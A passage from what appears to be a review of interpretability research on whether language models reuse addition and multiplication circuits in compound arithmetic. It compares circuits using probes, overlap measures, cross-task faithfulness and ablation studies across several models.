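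The model apparently computes the digit in one format and later converts it to the output format. If the same happens to the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3, the multiplication could use the 9 before it is converted, and the lens would miss it. Some of what Khandelwal and Pavlick report as direct processing could therefore involve an intermediate result that the lens missed. They repeated their analysis with a form of Patchscopes and found broadly similar routes, but the relationship with vocabulary geometry was much weaker (r² = 0.30).

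Wen and colleagues probed for the total of a column of digits and for the carry coming into it, but not for the sum of the first two numbers. The total and the carry became readable at layer 24, as did the answer digit that depends on them, so the probes found no stage at which the total and carry were readable but the digit was not. For a column containing 4, 5 and 6, we cannot tell from these results whether the model adds 4 and 5 first or adds all three at once.

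They also showed that a model can fail to use a value that a probe can read. Replacing the model's digits with the readings of a probe trained on correct digits fixed 32% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. However, the probe was a small neural network with two hidden layers, so it could have combined a column total and a carry itself. This makes it hard to know whether the model had already computed the correct digit or only the total and the carry.

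### Where the operands come together

If Llama-3-8B computes the 9, it can reuse its usual heads to deliver it only if the 9 forms before layer 15. Mamidanna and colleagues looked for such early results in sums of the form A + B + C. Up to layer 14, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token there. In 4 + 5 + 6, the vector at the 5 then reflects the 5 and the general form of the problem, but not the 4. No position can hold a 9 at this stage. As in their two-number experiment, the last position could then collect information only in layers 15 and 16. This reduced model correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model had solved.

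Llama-3-8B therefore does not need an early partial sum for A + B + C. Three of the heads in layers 15 and 16 attend mostly to one operand each, which suggests that the last position receives 4, 5 and 6 separately. The reduced model shows only what is sufficient, so the full model might still compute partial sums earlier. But preventing the last position from attending to other positions in layer 15 alone severely reduced the full model's performance on every task, which is consistent with the main route passing through that layer.

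Mamidanna and colleagues take their results as a sign that the model does not build up the answer in steps across positions. They cite similar non-compositional tendencies in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) by Csordás, Manning and Potts, who asked whether models use later layers to build on earlier results. But the experiment on A + B + C does not rule out steps at the last position. The lens first detected the final answer there around layer 24, several layers after the operands had arrived, and the team did not look for A + B in between. Li and colleagues looked for intermediate results at the last position of their model and found them. The two studies are compatible if models first gather the operands and then, for some expressions, combine them in stages.

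The three-number problems also contain only addition and subtraction. A model can add 4, 5 and 6 all at once, but it cannot treat the 3 in (4 + 5) × 3 as another number to add. The finding that early partial sums are unnecessary may therefore not extend to the compound problem.

### Shortcuts in longer calculations

Addition and subtraction allow a shortcut that makes intermediate results unnecessary. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on chains of one to five steps, such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, followed by a request for c. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so every number fitted in one token. Beyond the first step, test problems did not repeat calculations from the training set, so the model could not rely on memorised intermediate results.

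When the steps always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve them one at a time. It reached 100% accuracy on chains of the trained lengths, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. To test for intermediate results, Lin and colleagues patched in activations from two kinds of altered problem:

- In the first, a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10. The operands differ from the original, but d is still 15.
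- In the second, a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, so d is 9.

Replacing activations from after the second step had little effect when d stayed the same and a larger effect when it changed. This is expected if the model carries forward the value of d rather than the numbers used to compute it. The same comparison would work for (4 + 5) × 3, using (2 + 7) × 3 to keep the sum and (2 + 6) × 3 to change it. The comparison is not conclusive on its own, because if a single vector held the 2 and the 7 separately, replacing the whole vector would also leave the answer at 27.

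A model trained on shuffled steps solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and almost all of those it solved had no step that subtracted a variable. When five-step problems were given in forward order, it solved 92% of those with no such step, 20% of those with one, and 3% of those with four.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, the model can compute 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 without working out a or b. If the second step is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 have to change sign, so chaining the numbers as they appear gives the wrong answer. The model trained on ordered steps did only slightly worse on such problems.

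They found a similar weakness in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, when the models had to answer three-step problems without writing anything out. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems that had no such steps, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. But the evidence for large models is only behavioural. The models could use intermediate results and still be bad at subtracting them, and the title's claim about transformers in general is broader than these experiments can support.

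A model that solves 4 + 5 + 6 or A + B − C may have added the signed numbers all at once, without computing an intermediate result. This shortcut fails for (4 + 5) × 3, because dropping the brackets gives 4 + 5 × 3 = 19 instead of 27. Bracketed problems that mix addition and multiplication are therefore better than longer sums for testing whether a model computes intermediate results.

### Drawing conclusions from a 9 or its absence

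If the 9 appears under the lens, the model has the sum in a readable form, which is a good reason to go on to test for reuse. The reason is weaker if only a probe finds the 9, until a control rules out the operands as the source of the probe's result. Neither result shows that the multiplication uses the 9. Researchers have much better evidence that it does if changing the 9 to an 8, while leaving the operands in the prompt alone, changes the answer from 27 to 24. Direct computation then becomes unlikely for that problem, though chaining and duplication both remain possible.

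Failing to find a 9 is harder to interpret. With the lens alone, it means only that the sum never ranked highly in the output format at the positions examined. Searching with probes at every layer and position gives stronger evidence, especially if the probes also cover the periodic features that models use for numbers, such as the last digit of the sum. If that search fails and changing the supposed sum has no systematic effect, there is only a weak case that a multiplication circuit receives a 9 as an input, though the model may still use other parts of both circuits.

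Models seem to solve different problems in different ways, so researchers can also compare the problems with a 9 to those without one. If the second circuit uses the 9 as its input, then in the problems with a 9, ablating the single-operation circuits should do more damage, and swapping in the 8 from 2 + 6 should produce 24 more often.

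## Comparing circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness

Finding the intermediate result 9 inside the model does not show which components produced it. To test whether the model reuses its components for 4 + 5 when it solves (4 + 5) × 3, researchers can find a circuit for each problem type with the same method and compare the two. They can count the components the circuits share, or run one task through the other task's circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

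### Two measures of overlap

If $A$ and $B$ are two circuits, written as sets of components or of connections, there are two common ways to score what they share:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \qquad\qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 only if the circuits are identical, so even perfect chaining gives a value well below 1. If the circuit for 4 + 5 has 40 components and the circuit for (4 + 5) × 3 has 100, including all 40, the IoU is 0.4. Intersection over minimum divides the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit and gives 1, which better describes a small circuit inside a larger one.

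Intersection over minimum can be high even for unrelated tasks, because a circuit that takes up most of the model contains nearly every other circuit. It also adds no information beyond IoU if researchers give every task's circuit the same share of the model. The two circuits are then the same size, so if they share a fraction $s$ of their parts, intersection over minimum is $s$ and IoU is $s/(2-s)$. To test for containment, it is therefore better to use the smallest circuit that reaches a given level of faithfulness on each task.

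Both measures depend on whether one counts components or the connections between them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares tasks where a language model rates text, reports much higher IoU for components than for connections at the same cutoff. Components can overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. Using EAP-IG, Li and Subramani found IoUs of 0.62 to 1.00 for every pair of tasks in the Gemma-2 models.

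### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits that each contain a random share $p$ of a model's components have an expected intersection of $p^2$ of the model and a union of $2p - p^2$, so

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For two 10% circuits this is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. It is 0.026 for 5% circuits and 0.013 for 2.5% circuits. The chance value of intersection over minimum is the larger circuit's share of the model.

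This baseline assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a circuit, which is unrealistic. MLP blocks are large, there are few of them, and some matter for almost any task. Take a model with 28 layers, each with 24 attention heads and one MLP block, which makes 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks. Two circuits of 70 components each include all 28 MLP blocks and fill their other 42 places with heads chosen at random:

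- The number of heads they share by chance is 42 × 42 / 672, or about 2.6.
- The intersection is 28 + 2.6 = 30.6 components.
- The union is 140 − 30.6 = 109.4 components.
- The IoU is 30.6 / 109.4, or about 0.28.

The two tasks share nothing specific, yet the IoU is more than five times the simple baseline. A significance test does not help if it makes the same assumption. Hanna and colleagues test overlaps with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that two random sets of given sizes share at least $k$ members. In this example, about 31 components are shared and 7 would be expected by chance, so the result would be highly significant. A fairer baseline replaces heads with random heads and MLP blocks with random MLP blocks. Computing the IoU over heads alone also works, and gives 0.03 here.

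Overlap has a practical ceiling as well as a floor. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, split the problems for a single task into two halves and found a circuit for each. The two circuits, each with the top 5% of connections, had an IoU of only 0.58. Overlap between tasks should therefore be read against a range of about 0.03 to 0.58 rather than 0 to 1, although the ceiling may be different for arithmetic.

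### An early case: 78% of heads shared

The best-known early evidence of reuse between tasks comes from Merullo and colleagues, who compared the gift-giving and colour-recall tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and "mover heads" later copy the chosen name or colour to the output. Between these steps, the gift task uses the inhibition heads described earlier, while the colour task uses three other heads that give the mover heads information about which object the question is about.

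The gift and colour circuits share 25 attention heads. Another four heads are only in the gift circuit and three are only in the colour circuit, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of about the same size, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would have an IoU of roughly 4%. The team patched only attention heads, so shared MLP blocks did not inflate the overlap.

For comparison, they traced two more circuits, one for completing a date range with a later year and one for naming capital cities. The colour circuit contained 4 of the 18 components in the date circuit (22%) and 4 of the 16 in the capital-city circuit (25%). Each percentage is the overlap divided by the size of one circuit, so it is closer to intersection over minimum than to IoU. Measured as IoU, like the 78%, both would be lower.

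The interventions are stronger evidence than the count of shared heads because they show that the same heads interact in the same way on different inputs. Forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours had already helped the model on the colour task. When the team did the same to a fourth head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, accuracy rose further, from 81.5% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. As expected from the gift circuit, the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

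The overlap count also did not hold in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet at least four of the top ten heads for the gift task in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks, so heads can function similarly across tasks even when the top ten don't overlap.

### Running a task through another task's circuit

To measure the cross-task faithfulness of the circuit for 4 + 5 on the compound problem, researchers would proceed as follows:

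1. Find the connections that matter for problems like 4 + 5 = and keep the list.
2. Run the model on a corrupted compound problem, such as (2 + 6) × 4 =, and store what every connection carries.
3. Run the model on (4 + 5) × 3 =. Connections on the list carry whatever their source computes in this run, and all others carry the stored values.
4. Measure how strongly the model prefers 27 to 32, the answer to the corrupted problem.

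In general, for a target task $A$ and a circuit $E_B$ found on task $B$, connection $e$ carries

$$a_e = \begin{cases} a_e(x^A) & \text{if } e \in E_B \\ a_e(\tilde{x}^A) & \text{if } e \notin E_B \end{cases}$$

where $x^A$ is the clean input and $\tilde{x}^A$ the corrupted input, both from task $A$. The score has the same form as ordinary faithfulness:

$$F(A, B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - b'_A}{b_A - b'_A}$$

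Here $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the score on task $A$ when only the circuit from task $B$ works normally, and both baselines come from task $A$.

The experiment transfers only the set of connections from one task to the other, so no activation from a run on 4 + 5 = enters the run on (4 + 5) × 3 =. It can show that the connections used for 4 + 5 suffice for the compound problem, but not that the model could take a 9 from one task and use it in the other. The set specifies components but not positions in the prompt, so it fits prompts of different lengths.

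The corrupted problem should change all three numbers. If it kept the 3, as in (2 + 6) × 3, the stored values would already contain the correct 3, and the circuit would get credit for that number without having to pass it along.

Unlike IoU, cross-task faithfulness has a direction. The circuit for (4 + 5) × 3 may suffice for 4 + 5 even if the circuit for 4 + 5 does not suffice for (4 + 5) × 3. Researchers often divide $F(A,B)$ by $F(A,A)$, the score of the target task's own circuit, so that a value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the task's own. This makes tasks easier to compare, but it can hide poor performance by the task's own circuit.

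### How well overlap predicts faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues compared the measures on nine tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject–verb agreement, naming a capital city's country, naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other gems") and three versions of the date-range task. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. They then computed the IoU for every pair of circuits and ran each circuit on the other tasks.

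Overlap and cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost no overlap have low faithfulness on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits have high faithfulness. At intermediate levels, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for categories and for capitals had a component IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two versions of the date-range task had a similar IoU, 0.64, but faithfulness was high in both directions.

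Part of the explanation is that the category circuit was much larger than the others. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried a directional measure, the share of the target's circuit that the other circuit contains. It captured the broad reach of the category circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs. Another reason is that some connections matter far more than others. The connection from the input to the first MLP block is often essential, and a circuit without it can fail despite a high overlap. One circuit for the gift task contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit found by hand but had a faithfulness of zero.

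Results from larger models are similar. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit fell short of the target's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The median IoU was 0.54 where both transferred and 0.55 where only one did, so overlap did not distinguish these cases. It was somewhat lower, 0.45, where neither transferred.

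Low overlap does not prove that the mechanisms are separate either, because a single task can have several faithful circuits with little in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness.

### Sums of two and three numbers

One of the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested nearly compares single and compound arithmetic. They found one circuit for a + b = and another for a + b + c = in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solves about 97% of both kinds of problem. Each circuit contained the top 5% of connections by EAP-IG score.

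| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on two-number sums | Faithfulness on three-number sums |
|---|---|---|
| Two-number sums | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Three-number sums | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Each circuit did as well on the other task as that task's own circuit, but their IoU was only 0.36. For circuits of equal size, this means they shared 53% of their connections. Some pairs had a higher IoU even though neither circuit transferred. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for recalling the third and eighth items in a list had an IoU of 0.46, but the third-item circuit reached a faithfulness of only 0.39 on the eighth-item task, compared with 0.93 for that task's own circuit.

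The transfer from two-number to three-number sums is less certain than it appears from the table. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, the two-number circuit scored 0.83 on three-number sums, while the three-number circuit scored 0.91. When the team pooled both kinds of sum and grouped them automatically by which connections mattered, the circuit from the two-number group worked only on two-number sums, but the circuit from the three-number group worked on both.

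Even full transfer would not show that the model uses one adder twice, and the order of the layers rules this out for 4 + 5 + 6. The model may instead gather all three numbers and add them at once using the same heads and MLP blocks. It could also perform two separate additions with different neurons in the same blocks. The comparison could miss this because each connection joins whole components and 5% of this model's connections is about 50,000. The result is good evidence of locational reuse at this granularity, but it does not settle whether there is functional reuse. Because the problems contain only addition, it also does not show how a sum reaches a multiplier.

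Another of their experiments shows that one circuit can be faithful to two tasks without using the same mechanism for both. The circuit for two-number addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which box holds which object, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its connections (98%) were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had largely merged the two. The same could happen with compound arithmetic if the model uses a mixture of methods, so researchers should find separate circuits for problems with and without a readable intermediate result.

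### Compound arithmetic with and without the calculation

A borrowed circuit can score well by reading numbers without doing any arithmetic. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, included tasks that help separate reading numbers from doing arithmetic. They mainly tested whether language and arithmetic use different circuits, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-2-2B.

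Two of their ten tasks require the model to evaluate an expression with three numbers and two operations, chosen from addition, subtraction and multiplication. One gives the expression in digits ("The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is") and the other in words. Three control tasks use similar expressions but drop the calculation:

- Spelling out: turn 2 * 12 + 3 into "two times twelve plus three".
- The reverse: turn the words back into digits and symbols.
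- Precedence: name the part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, which is 2 * 5.

The other tasks were school-style word problems and four language tasks, such as subject–verb agreement. Each task had 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The team found circuits with EAP-IG and defined them in three ways: the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest set of connections with faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task.

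They describe the IoUs as generally low. Overlap was relatively strong only between the two calculation tasks and between the two spelling tasks. Calculation circuits did not overlap much with spelling circuits, although both kinds of task can start from the same expression. The circuits therefore seem to depend more on what the model has to do than on whether it sees digits or words.

The faithfulness scores are less clear-cut. The table shows how well circuits from seven of the tasks perform the calculation in digits, using the top 2.5% of connections. These scores have not been divided by the task's own score.

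| Circuit found on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Calculation in words | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Words to digits | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Precedence | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
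| Subject–verb agreement | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

In the Qwen models, the circuit for calculation in words did about as well as the task's own circuit. A large part of this transfer may come from connections that read the prompt and carry numbers to the last position, rather than from shared machinery for calculation. The spelling circuits, which come from tasks without any calculation, reached 67% to 90% of the own circuit's score in the Llama and Qwen models, and even the circuit for subject–verb agreement reached about 40% in Qwen3-8B. The difference in score between the circuit for calculation in words and the spelling circuits is therefore a better measure of shared calculation, and in Qwen3-8B it is only 0.07 to 0.13.

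Circuit size accounts for some of this. The top 2.5% of connections recovered 95% or more of performance on spelling out in the Llama and Qwen models, but only about 60% on calculation. Spelling out is the easier task, so its circuit probably contained connections it did not need, and some of these may have helped with calculation. In support of this explanation, cross-task scores in Qwen3-8B fell when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest sufficient circuits, especially the scores of the spelling circuits. The broad separation between language and arithmetic remained at all three sizes.

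The precedence circuit did not transfer well to calculation in any model. Transfer the other way is hard to judge, because in Qwen3-8B the calculation circuit scored 0.36 on precedence, and the three language circuits other than sentence parsing scored almost as high, at 0.31 to 0.35. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models have no fixed circuit for working out the order of operations and may combine several numbers at once. Their result is compatible with this, but a model could also calculate in the right order without the connections it uses to name the first step when asked.

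Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude about calculation from the scores. Kisako and colleagues found and tested the circuits on the first token of the answer. That token is just "two" when the task is to spell out 2 * 12 + 3, and it is the 2 of 27 when the Qwen and Gemma models, which split numbers into digits, calculate the result. They later scored whole answers for four tasks in Qwen3-8B, and the pattern for calculation in words changed little. The calculation set also mixes expressions such as 2 * 12 + 3 and 13 − 4 + 9, so each circuit may merge several methods.

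### The missing single-operation condition

None of the ten tasks is a single arithmetic operation, so the experiment cannot show whether 2 * 12 + 3 uses the circuits for 2 * 12 and 24 + 3. It can only compare the circuits for compound arithmetic with those for language, spelling and other compound arithmetic tasks.

To test this, researchers would have to add one task for each operation in the same template, such as "The answer to 4 + 5 = is" and "The answer to 9 * 3 = is", along with bracketed problems such as (4 + 5) * 3. The clean and corrupted problems should have the same operators but different numbers, so that the circuits reflect the numbers and not the form of the expression. The answers should cover similar ranges in all three tasks. Otherwise, the addition and multiplication circuits might differ only because products such as 27 are larger than sums such as 9.

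The team would then run the addition and multiplication circuits on the compound problems, and the compound circuit on both single operations. If the model reuses the addition circuit, that circuit should score higher on (4 + 5) * 3 than three controls of the same size: a random circuit, the spelling-out circuit for the same expressions, and the circuit for an operation the problem does not contain, such as subtraction. The last control matters because all four operations use some of the same heads to read their numbers.

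Even a model that chains the two operations perfectly could have low cross-task faithfulness, so a low score needs careful interpretation. The addition circuit has no multiplier, so it should not produce 27 for (4 + 5) × 3 by itself. The compound circuit may fail on 4 + 5 because it never has to output the intermediate 9. Combining the addition and multiplication circuits does not fully solve the problem, since the connection that carries the 9 from the adder to the multiplier may be in neither circuit. A combined test should therefore keep all the connections among the two circuits' components, including those that neither addition nor multiplication needs alone.

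## Ablating one task's circuit and testing another task

A circuit for one operation should fail on (4 + 5) × 3 when run alone, even if the model relies on it for that problem. Researchers can test for this reliance by removing (ablating) the addition circuit from an otherwise intact model and measuring how much worse the model does on compound problems. This drop in performance is the ablation transfer from addition to the compound task.

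### The design

A basic experiment has four steps:

1. Find the circuit for problems like 4 + 5 =.
2. Ablate every component in it.
3. Measure accuracy on new problems of four kinds: 4 + 5, 9 × 3, (4 + 5) × 3 and an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities.
4. Repeat the experiment with the circuits for multiplication and for capital cities, and with a random set of components of the same size.

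If the model adds 4 and 5 with its usual addition circuit, ablating that circuit should make accuracy on (4 + 5) × 3 collapse. But accuracy could also collapse without any reuse of an adder. The circuit may include parts used in almost every task, such as the first MLP block. It may also include parts that read numbers without adding them, such as the three heads that all four operations share in Llama-3-8B. Compound problems may also be fragile, since a model that can barely solve (4 + 5) × 3 can fail after minor damage that leaves it able to do easier tasks.

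Testing 9 × 3 and capital cities helps test the first two explanations, but is less useful for testing fragility. If the model still solves 9 × 3 without the addition circuit, 9 × 3 may just be easy. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. Neuropsychologists use this term when one brain injury impairs task A but spares task B, and another does the opposite. Difficulty cannot explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. In arithmetic, removing the addition circuit should impair 4 + 5 and spare 9 × 3, and removing the multiplication circuit should do the reverse. If the model fails (4 + 5) × 3 after either removal, but still solves it after losing the capital-city circuit or random components, it probably needs something specific to each operation.

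The following invented accuracies, in percent, would support reuse:

| Ablated components | 4 + 5 | 9 × 3 | (4 + 5) × 3 | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 95 | 80 | 97 |
| Addition circuit | 6 | 88 | 5 | 94 |
| Multiplication circuit | 91 | 4 | 6 | 93 |
| Capital-city circuit | 93 | 90 | 73 | 8 |
| Random, same size | 95 | 91 | 74 | 95 |

These would not:

| Ablated components | 4 + 5 | 9 × 3 | (4 + 5) × 3 | Capital cities |
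|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 95 | 80 | 97 |
| Addition circuit | 6 | 11 | 5 | 30 |
| Multiplication circuit | 9 | 4 | 6 | 33 |
| Capital-city circuit | 14 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Random, same size | 95 | 91 | 74 | 95 |

Ablating the addition circuit has the same effect on (4 + 5) × 3 in both tables, and the effect of ablating random components is also the same in both. But when ablating the capital-city circuit does as much damage as ablating the addition circuit, the three circuits probably consist mostly of components that every task needs. The model might still reuse its adder, but the experiment could not show it. If ablating the addition circuit made accuracy on 4 + 5 collapse while accuracy on (4 + 5) × 3 stayed near 80%, that would be evidence against reuse, although other components might have taken over from the ablated ones.

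Removing the whole addition circuit from Llama-3-8B would also remove the heads that deliver the operands for 9 × 3, so the model would be unlikely to produce the pattern that supports reuse. A better experiment would remove only the parts of the addition circuit that the multiplication circuit lacks. Even a perfect result would not establish functional reuse, because ablation can show that solving (4 + 5) × 3 requires certain neurons, but not that those neurons add 4 and 5 when solving that problem.

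### How specific circuits are

The best evidence on whether circuits are specific enough for this design comes from Li and Subramani. They used six tasks:

- two-digit addition, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 ="
- Boolean logic, such as "true and (false or true)"
- the gift-giving task
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard

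The five models were Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B.

For each task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, usually the top 10% of components. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these. They then set that circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They ran this procedure on attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again on individual MLP neurons, with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies the change in a component's activation by a measure of sensitivity, but it computes sensitivity using modified rules that preserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

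As a control, they ablated random components from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type. They then calculated accuracy with the random components ablated minus accuracy with the circuit ablated, as a fraction of the full model's accuracy. This averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, so ablating the circuit lowered accuracy much more than ablating the random components did.

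To find out whether the damage was specific to the task, they compared a task's own circuit with the circuits of the other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}| - 1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tasks. Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 90 points, and that removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 40 points on average. The gap is then 50 points. A gap of zero means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's.

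The gaps, in percentage points and averaged over the six tasks, were:

| Model | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
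| Mean | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits were made of heads and whole MLP blocks, removing one task's circuit had almost the same effect as removing another's. The results therefore resemble the invented table that does not support reuse, even though they passed the random control. A team that removed such an addition circuit and found that (4 + 5) × 3 failed would learn very little. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros changed the average gaps only to 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and to 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

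The size of the ablation explains part of the contrast. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit contained about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma-2-2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating that many blocks would disrupt most tasks. It also weakens the random control for addition, because hardly any MLP blocks outside the circuit were left to match it. In contrast, the neuron-level circuits in Gemma-2-2B contained on average less than 1% of its MLP neurons. They also contained no attention heads, so they could not overlap through the heads that read the prompt.

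Results at other sizes show the same pattern. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models even at the coarse level. When they increased the share of neurons from 10% to 30%, the average gap with EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. An experiment on compound arithmetic should therefore start with small ablations and increase them gradually to see whether compound problems fail before or after unrelated tasks.

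### Shared and exclusive parts

A gap near zero can hide a task-specific mechanism inside a largely general circuit. Li and Subramani therefore split each pair of circuits into a shared core and two parts, each exclusive to one circuit. They ablated each part separately. For this analysis, they kept only the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in the circuit for every prompt.

For five of the six tasks, removing the shared core did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one of those tasks hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on that task, or more. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components may be noise from the attribution method, or may be relevant to the task but not enough to support it on their own.

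Addition was the exception. Ablating the exclusive part of its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This is good evidence that the models have components that matter much more for addition than for recalling names or answering science questions. Several of these components are probably whole MLP blocks, since the circuit for each addition prompt in Llama-3.2-3B included practically all 28 blocks, while circuits for the other tasks included 17 to 22 on average. That would fit with MLP blocks producing the answer to single operations.

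But the exclusive part is exclusive only in comparison with five tasks that involve no arithmetic. It could contain the adder, or anything else that two-digit numbers require. A loss of 25% on other tasks is also substantial. To study (4 + 5) × 3, researchers would need to make the same split between addition and multiplication:

- If the model reuses the adder, removing the addition-only part should ruin 4 + 5 and (4 + 5) × 3 but spare 9 × 3.
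- If it reuses the multiplier, removing the multiplication-only part should ruin 9 × 3 and (4 + 5) × 3 but spare 4 + 5.
- Removing the shared core should harm all three, and this would be uninformative about either operation.

For example, the six circuits that Li and Subramani found in Llama-3.2-3B shared a core of 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads, in layer 15, directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the gift-giving task. It seems to collect information from whichever tokens the current task is about. If ablating such a head damaged both 4 + 5 and (4 + 5) × 3, that would be locational reuse of a general reading component.

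### Disagreement between methods and units

These conclusions depend on which components the attribution method selects. The two methods' scores for the same components were only weakly correlated (0.36 on average). Changing the method could also alter a circuit more than changing the task. At the component level, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for circuits that the two methods found for the same task.

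For neurons, the two methods' circuits overlapped most on addition, with IoUs of 0.32 to 0.43 compared with an average of 0.16 across tasks. Both methods produced large neuron-level gaps in every model, so the finding that fine-grained circuits are more specific is fairly secure. A study of compound arithmetic should still repeat its ablations with a second method, especially if it uses whole heads and MLP blocks.

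Neurons pose a different problem because few recur from one prompt to the next. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components in each prompt's circuit, but only 3.9% of the neurons. One would expect this if a model adds with a bag of heuristics. Researchers who keep only the neurons that matter for at least half of the prompts may exclude much of the mechanism they want to test.

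The gift-giving task is an extreme case, because ablating its neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani then studied the task in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations using a few features from a large set. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across gift-giving prompts again left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the features that mattered for each prompt greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. Similarly, a circuit built from many problems of the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =" might partly represent the template instead of the sum.

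Features were about as specific as neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the average gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, with an average of 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Removing the addition circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition, whether the circuit was made of features or neurons.

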